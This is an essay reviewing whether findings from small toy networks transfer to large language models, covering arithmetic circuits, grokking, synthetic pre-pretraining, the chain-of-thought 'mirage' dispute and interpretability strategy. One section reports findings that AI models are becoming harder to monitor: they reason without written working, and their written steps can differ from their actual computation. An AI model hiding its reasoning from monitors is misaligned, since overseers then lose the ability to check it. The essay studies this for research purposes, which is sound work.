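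Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), from two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two Llama 3 models. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. In 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 along with the rest of the range, and neurons that respond to other patterns narrow down the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a single algorithm.

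The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. The standard was fairly loose. A neuron counted as a match if its most activating inputs overlapped by more than 60% with those expected for a pattern, and the researchers had compiled the list of patterns by looking at neurons.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that takes input from the T = 10 circle will respond to certain last digits, which looks like a heuristic, and many such neurons together could carry out the rotation. The accounts differ on how organised these neurons are. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons that jointly build a representation of the sum, while Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules that each support a range of answers.

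### Six months after August

A newer study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the neurons are more organised than a bag of heuristics, but that the rotation method doesn't carry over in the most obvious way. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and small networks add on a circle by rotation, so the natural prediction is that Llama moves six places round a circle of twelve months.

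The model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying internal activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they copied it in the other direction, the model gave the total, such as 14 (or sometimes, oddly, 114), in over 60% of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March, so the model hadn't yet reduced them to a month.

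On questions such as "twenty months after October", the model often failed to convert the total to a month, even when it had calculated the total correctly. For 63% of the months questions it got wrong, copying its activity into an ordinary addition problem produced the right total.

The researchers traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's total. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together indicate the correct angle. In the group with period 2, one neuron responds to odd sums and the other to even ones. Without these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

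Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues found, but together the groups form something much more like Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. In questions about months, days and hours, roughly 17 of the neurons receive one number through one set of weights and the other through a second set, then multiply the results. The trigonometric identities also require multiplication, although Feucht and colleagues didn't show that the neurons calculate these identities. They studied only one model in detail. To change its answers by adjusting the circles directly, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the model may carry some of the same information.

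The small networks were thus a better guide to how language models represent numbers than to how they calculate with months. Even so, circles in a language model's number representations don't prove that it learned to add in the same way as a small network did. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns appear in number representations across language models. In models trained only on addition, however, these patterns depended on how the text was split into tokens. When long numbers took several tokens, the model had to calculate sums modulo 1,000, which produced circles. Several strategies worked when each number was a single token, and the result depended unpredictably on the optimiser.

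### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Grokking is harder to look for in a large language model than circular representations are. The small networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times. It therefore has no long period of training only on examples it has already memorised.

In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou looked for grokking in the saved checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They reported that benchmark scores kept improving after the loss on samples of the training text had stopped falling. This happened at different times for different samples, so the model did not grok all at once. OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, and the routes that different samples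 took became more alike over the same period.

This is a looser form of grokking than in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same pairs of numbers throughout, so new information couldn't explain its late improvement. OLMoE was still training on new text while its benchmark scores rose, and may have learned what it needed for the benchmarks from that text. The change in routes suggests that the model was also processing old text differently, but doesn't identify an algorithm that replaced memorisation.

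Arithmetic, the one skill whose mechanism researchers know fairly well, gives little support to the idea that models switch mechanisms late in training. Nikankin and colleagues also examined earlier stages of training. The heuristics developed gradually and explained most of the model's correct answers from early on, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu suggests that grokking comes from gaps in the training data. A model that sees one-step and three-step problems but no two-step problems may learn the three-step ones only after very long training, and at an unpredictable time. If so, large models should be most likely to grok skills for which the web has easy and hard examples but few in between. This prediction would be hard to test on web text because researchers would first have to sort the examples by difficulty.

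### Cellular automata before natural text

The strongest claim about synthetic data is that it can make a model better at learning language. Researchers test this through pre-pretraining, a brief stage of training on synthetic data before normal pretraining.

In March 2026, Lee, Han and colleagues reported large benefits from training on data that contained no words, in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. The data came from a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random weights determined each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its eight neighbours. Each training sequence used a new set of random weights, and the language model could predict the next grid well only by working out the resulting rule from earlier grids. The researchers discarded sequences as too simple if a file-compression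 program could shrink them by half or more.

Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights were trained first on 164 million tokens of data from cellular automata, then on natural text. The model with 3 billion weights ended with 6% lower perplexity than one trained only on natural text, and reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a 6% reduction means that the loss is about 0.06 lower. In another comparison, a first stage on cellular automata did better than a first stage on ten times as much natural text. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 tries rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

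Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that much of this advantage can depend on the ordinary model's starting values. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with a model of 400 million weights and found that pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4%, a similar result. They then reduced the spread of the random numbers in the starting token vectors from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of pre-pretraining disappeared. The synthetic stage may have partly made up for poor starting values. The researchers didn't readjust the amount of synthetic data for the new starting values, so the experiment doesn't show the best that pre-pretraining could do.

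In more thorough experiments with a model of 336 million weights, they tried several starting methods and amounts of synthetic data and kept the best combination for each amount of natural text. The synthetic data were the cellular automata and strings of matching brackets, another popular choice. Both helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text followed. At 1 billion tokens, the benefit had disappeared with the best starting method, although it remained with worse ones.

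In these comparisons, the synthetic stage was added to the normal training. When synthetic data and natural text shared a fixed amount of computing power, the synthetic stage never lowered the loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating them helped more than any of the synthetic data. A model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens didn't benefit either.

These results make the original claim doubtful for models of this size, but they don't directly refute it for larger ones. Lee and colleagues' biggest model had 3 billion weights, and on one natural dataset their gains were larger at 3 billion than at 1.6 billion. Checking whether the same problem affects that result would require repeating it with better starting values.

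Stern and colleagues also found that models soon lost their ability to predict the synthetic data once training on natural text began. When synthetic data made up 5% of every batch throughout training instead, the models kept this ability, but their performance on natural text didn't clearly improve.

### Skills that the average loss can miss

Pre-pretraining could still help with particular skills that have little effect on the average loss. In *Logic Before Language* (August 2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of natural text. Its final perplexity was only 0.97% lower than an ordinary model's. On 17 simple language tasks, however, it averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model, and reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of natural text.

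The choice of tasks may exaggerate the difference. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with pre-pretraining had reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model learned. This matters less for the comparison with other kinds of pre-pretraining, because a task was kept if any of those models reached 80%. The model with the closest score, which was trained first on brackets, averaged 80.3%.

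Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked for a more specific effect using synthetic data that describe a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. For example, if A and B are added, one item is removed and C is added, the model has to list A and C. These data added only about 1% to the training tokens.

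After pretraining on natural text and fine-tuning, a model with 135 million weights scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several facts, although its loss on natural text had hardly changed. The gains came mostly on questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent benefit on questions that required comparing separate facts. A small network that had learned the stack task before natural text also learned Allen-Zhu's Depo task faster, which fits this pattern.

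Two controls make it less likely that the synthetic stage merely gave the models better starting values. In the first, the researchers replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first to leave. The loss on natural text was similar, but the benefit for multi-step questions disappeared. In the second, where the network trained on Depo directly after the stack task, they shuffled the trained weights within each matrix before the Depo training. This kept the sizes of the weights but destroyed their arrangement, and the network learned Depo much worse.

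Stern and colleagues suggest mixing synthetic data into natural text to prevent forgetting. Shinnick and colleagues found that mixing in synthetic data was far less effective than training on it in a separate first stage, and that training on the stack task after natural text did not help. One study measured loss on natural text, while the other measured performance on multi-step questions after fine-tuning. A model may forget how to predict the synthetic data and still keep something useful from it, but so far the evidence for this comes from models with at most 360 million weights.

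## When a small-model result can be carried to a large model

The work on Canon layers and on arithmetic took results from small networks and checked them in larger ones. Researchers often draw conclusions about large networks from small ones without this check. A dispute that began in August 2025 shows what can go wrong. It concerns chain of thought, the reasoning steps a language model writes before it answers.

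### The "mirage" dispute

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch to apply two kinds of operation to four-letter strings. A shift moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so HUSP becomes UHFC. A rotation moves the first letter to the end, so UHFC becomes HFCU. Each problem gave a string and two operations, and the network had to write the intermediate string and then the answer. The main network had about 68,000 weights.

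The networks were always right on the pairs of operations in their training data. When the researchers trained a network on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, two shifts in a row, it always wrote the correct intermediate string but gave the right answer 0.01% of the time. In a similar test, a network trained only on shifting and then rotating had to shift HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, then rotated it to HFCU instead of shifting it back to HUSP.

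Even the 0.01% was luck, because shifting and rotating give the same result for strings like ANAN. Such strings make up 26 of the 456,976 possible ones, or about 0.006%.

Changes in length were just as damaging. Networks trained on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, and networks trained on two operations failed on one or three. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain of thought, including in large pretrained models, is a "brittle mirage", pattern matching that breaks down even slightly outside the training data.

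This is a convincing description of these networks, but their training data did little to favour a more general solution. In the three-pair experiment, a rotation always followed a shift in first place, so the network could fit the data without using the second instruction whenever the first was a shift. Every string had four letters, so "write four letters" fitted the data as well as "write as many letters as the question has". Raventós and colleagues and Sethi and colleagues both found that networks generalise once the training data contain enough different tasks or combinations. With ten operations instead of two, there would be a hundred possible pairs instead of four.

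Fine-tuning on as little as 0.015% of the new data, which would be about 70 strings, quickly taught the network a missing combination. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch rather than real generalisation. Such quick learning could equally mean that the network could already perform both operations and only had to learn to read the second instruction.

The paper proves that the error on test problems is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test problems. This bound limits how large the error can be, but doesn't imply that it will be large. In the revised version, if the training and test problems don't overlap at all, the bound is at least twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't rule out any level of error.

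### Objections and later evidence

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because the network never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has taken the wrong one. Large models do this in ordinary language, with words like "wait". Goedecke also considered the networks far too small, and pointed out that people also reason badly outside their field. The experiment can't show that a model's reasoning is fake without a comparison with people or a definition of real reasoning.

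The first objection holds for this task but not for toy tasks in general, since the networks in Part 2.2 of "Physics of Language Models" learned to go back and correct their mistakes in school arithmetic.

The objection about size is now weaker, because the revised version of Zhao and colleagues' paper reports the same pattern in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter task. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs, but 8.52% and 0.01%, respectively, on new ones. However, each model trained on about 3 million examples of this narrow task (24,000 steps of 128 examples), which may have overridden more general abilities it already had.

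Other small networks have done much better. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with about a million weights on nested brackets. Writing out intermediate steps closed much of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems, and the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra tokens. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that transformers trained on problems of one to four steps solved every test problem of up to eleven steps.

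The transformers in the second study learned from rewards for correct answers, while Zhao and colleagues' networks learned to imitate written solutions. The transformers in the second study were also trained on problems of several lengths. Either difference could explain their better result. Yuan and colleagues' string experiments suggest that the training method explains it, because only reinforcement learning taught the model to combine functions. Small size alone evidently doesn't prevent this kind of generalisation.

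The broad conclusion is also hard to reconcile with what frontier models did in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and an outside committee accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). The problem was open, so the model can't have copied a solution from its training data.

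The new proof doesn't refute the weaker claim that models do better on problems that resemble their training data, since each step may be familiar even if the whole is not. But the proof can't be used to test this claim, because nobody can measure how far a theorem is from everything in a frontier model's training data.

### Reasoning that doesn't appear in the text

A finding from December 2026 raises a different problem, because Zhao and colleagues judged reasoning partly by the steps their networks wrote. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra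 could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

Written steps can also differ from the computation behind an answer. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), that such steps improve a model's results but don't necessarily reflect what happens inside it. For example, one of Zhao and colleagues' tiny networks, trained to shift and then rotate, was asked to rotate and then shift, and it got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. It had carried out the operations in the old order, which gives the same answer.

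The toy experiment clearly shows how a right answer can come with the wrong steps, and there is separate evidence of a similar mismatch in large models. The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that large models can't reason beyond their training data.

### What can happen to a result as models grow

In *What's the difference*, Liu replies to researchers who doubt that findings from small models will survive at scale. Liu distinguishes three outcomes:

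- Expansion, in which a phenomenon becomes more pronounced in large models. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks, for example, switched to memorising more readily when they were wider.
- Shrinkage, in which it becomes less visible. Stern and colleagues found that the benefit of training on synthetic data first disappeared as the amount of natural text grew.
- Transformation, in which it turns into a different phenomenon. Small networks add on a circle by rotation, while Llama turns months into ordinary numbers and adds those, using neurons that also form circles.

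Liu thinks the critics look only at shrinkage, and is betting on the other two. If everything turned out to shrink, Liu would side more firmly with the critics. Liu also argues that different phenomena in small and large models may have the same cause, so a small-model phenomenon can be worth studying even if it never appears in a large model.

That is reasonable, but it makes the idea of transformation easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the phenomenon changed form. To guard against this, researchers would have to name the shared cause and predict what other effects it should have in the large model.

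Liu's practical method is to interpolate between the toy model and the real one by changing one feature at a time. If researchers understand the toy model and the real one behaves differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and the feature they changed at that step is a clue to the reason. This also addresses the criticism that something may work in both models for different reasons.

Researchers can connect a toy setting to a real one by making the toy data more complex or by making the real data simpler. In a project that Liu supervised, a complex model behaved strangely on real data. A student made a simple dataset, but it produced different behaviour, and making it more complex didn't help. They then realised that they could start from the real data and simplify it by adjusting one of its parameters.

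For the letter task, one path would be to add more operations, then strings of different lengths, then reinforcement learning, then pretraining on natural text. But a single path can miss combinations of features. For example, variety in the data might help only when the network also learns by reinforcement. If a toy model and a real one differ in five ways, there are 32 possible combinations, and a path that changes one feature at a time covers only six of them, including both ends. The last steps towards a frontier model also cost the most.

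### Theories that hold only for large networks

Simon and colleagues expect the theory that describes realistic deep learning to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. They accept this because it allows a simple account of the cases that matter. They want researchers to state where a theory applies when they present it, as physicists do.

Gas pressure, for example, is steady because a vast number of molecules hit the walls of the container every moment. A box with three molecules has no steady pressure, but this doesn't refute the gas laws, which describe large numbers of molecules.

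On this view, a toy model that violates a theory of large networks isn't automatically a counterexample, and a success in a toy model doesn't confirm the theory if the toy lies outside its range. But researchers have to set that range beforehand, because a theory can't be refuted if they exclude each contrary case after finding it.

Simon and colleagues' position is compatible with Liu's. They expect a boundary around the cases a theory covers, and interpolation is a way to find it.

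### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Even when researchers find "the same" mechanism in two models, it may be the same in some respects and not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five:

- Function: parts of both models do the same job, wherever they are. Both might have an attention head that attends to the previous token.
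- Development: the parts appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- Relation: they work with other parts in the same way. An induction head, for example, depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.
- Configuration: they have a similar geometry in the space of weights or internal activity, such as numbers arranged in a circle.

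Trott tested two of these on previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds at each size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on sentences from ten stories and measured each head's attention to the preceding token.

Strong attention to the previous token emerged in all the models after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models it appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher level. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the smallest models, they were in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

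A researcher could therefore use a small Pythia model to predict roughly when these heads will form in a larger one, but not exactly where. The average correlation between the training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be strongly correlated, so the similar starting point is better evidence than these figures. All the models trained on the same text, and Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether they contributed to the models' predictions.

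### The case for working on large models directly

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by studying the models they care about. Stephen Casper made an early version of this case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), objecting that interpretability researchers tended to choose toy problems with simple solutions that people could easily think of. Coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part of studying a large model, so success on a toy problem may be weak evidence that a method will scale. Casper wanted researchers to judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks, such as finding flaws deliberately planted in a network.

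The objection is stronger for some toy problems than for others. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method only through careful investigation, although their network was small enough to search thoroughly.

Neel Nanda now favours more direct work too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable proxy task to stand in for it. They then try the simplest method that might work, even if it involves no interpretability, and find out quickly if it doesn't help with the task.

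Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Turning a model's internal activity into readable text had gone better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

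Neither team's argument is aimed mainly at toy models. Both teams gave up on explaining a network completely, but many toy-model researchers don't have that goal either. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability, the pursuit of complete understanding, and the study of how models learn as separate orientations, each with its own trade-offs.

Studying the large model directly is clearly better for some questions. Nobody could have used a network with a million weights to learn how long a problem GPT-6 Astra can solve without written working. But studying a finished model can't show what it would have learned from different data, whereas researchers can train small models on different data with little compute.

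Researchers who study large models directly also face a transfer problem, because the next model may differ from the one they studied. One answer is to automate the analysis and repeat it on every new model. Trott replies that researchers would then have many results but still need a theory to describe which models are alike and in what respects. Simon and colleagues also make a political argument for seeking general theory, that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

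### Checking a claim of transfer

A successful prediction about a large model is much stronger evidence for a toy-model claim if the researchers made it before they saw the large model's results, as Allen-Zhu did with most of the predictions about Canon layers. The prediction also has to be precise enough that the results could contradict it. Michaud and colleagues' test of quanta in Pythia was too loose, because almost any exponent they were likely to find would have been consistent with their prediction.

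Intermediate cases matter too, and they need to vary the task as well as the model's size. Zhao and colleagues tested many sizes between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, a wider range than most toy studies cover. But the task was very narrow at every size, so the results don't show what happens when the data become more varied. Baherwani and colleagues varied both the task and the model, but only up to 410 million weights.

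If the same intervention has the same effect in both models, that is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than if the two only look alike. For addition, researchers removed periodic components from both Nanda and colleagues' small network and Llama, and both did much worse. The interventions were similar but not identical, so they are weaker evidence than repeating the same test would be. For the letter task, researchers could add the same small number of missing combinations to the training data of a small network and a large one, and compare how much each improves.

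Finally, the researchers should have ruled out other explanations for the result in the large model. Stern and colleagues' test of starting values, which cast doubt on the advantage of Lee and colleagues' synthetic data, is a good example. The fine-tuned models in the mirage dispute need a similar control. Before any fine-tuning, researchers could describe the two letter operations to LLaMA3-8B in plain words and ask it to apply them in new combinations. If it succeeded before fine-tuning but failed after, the narrow training would be the cause.
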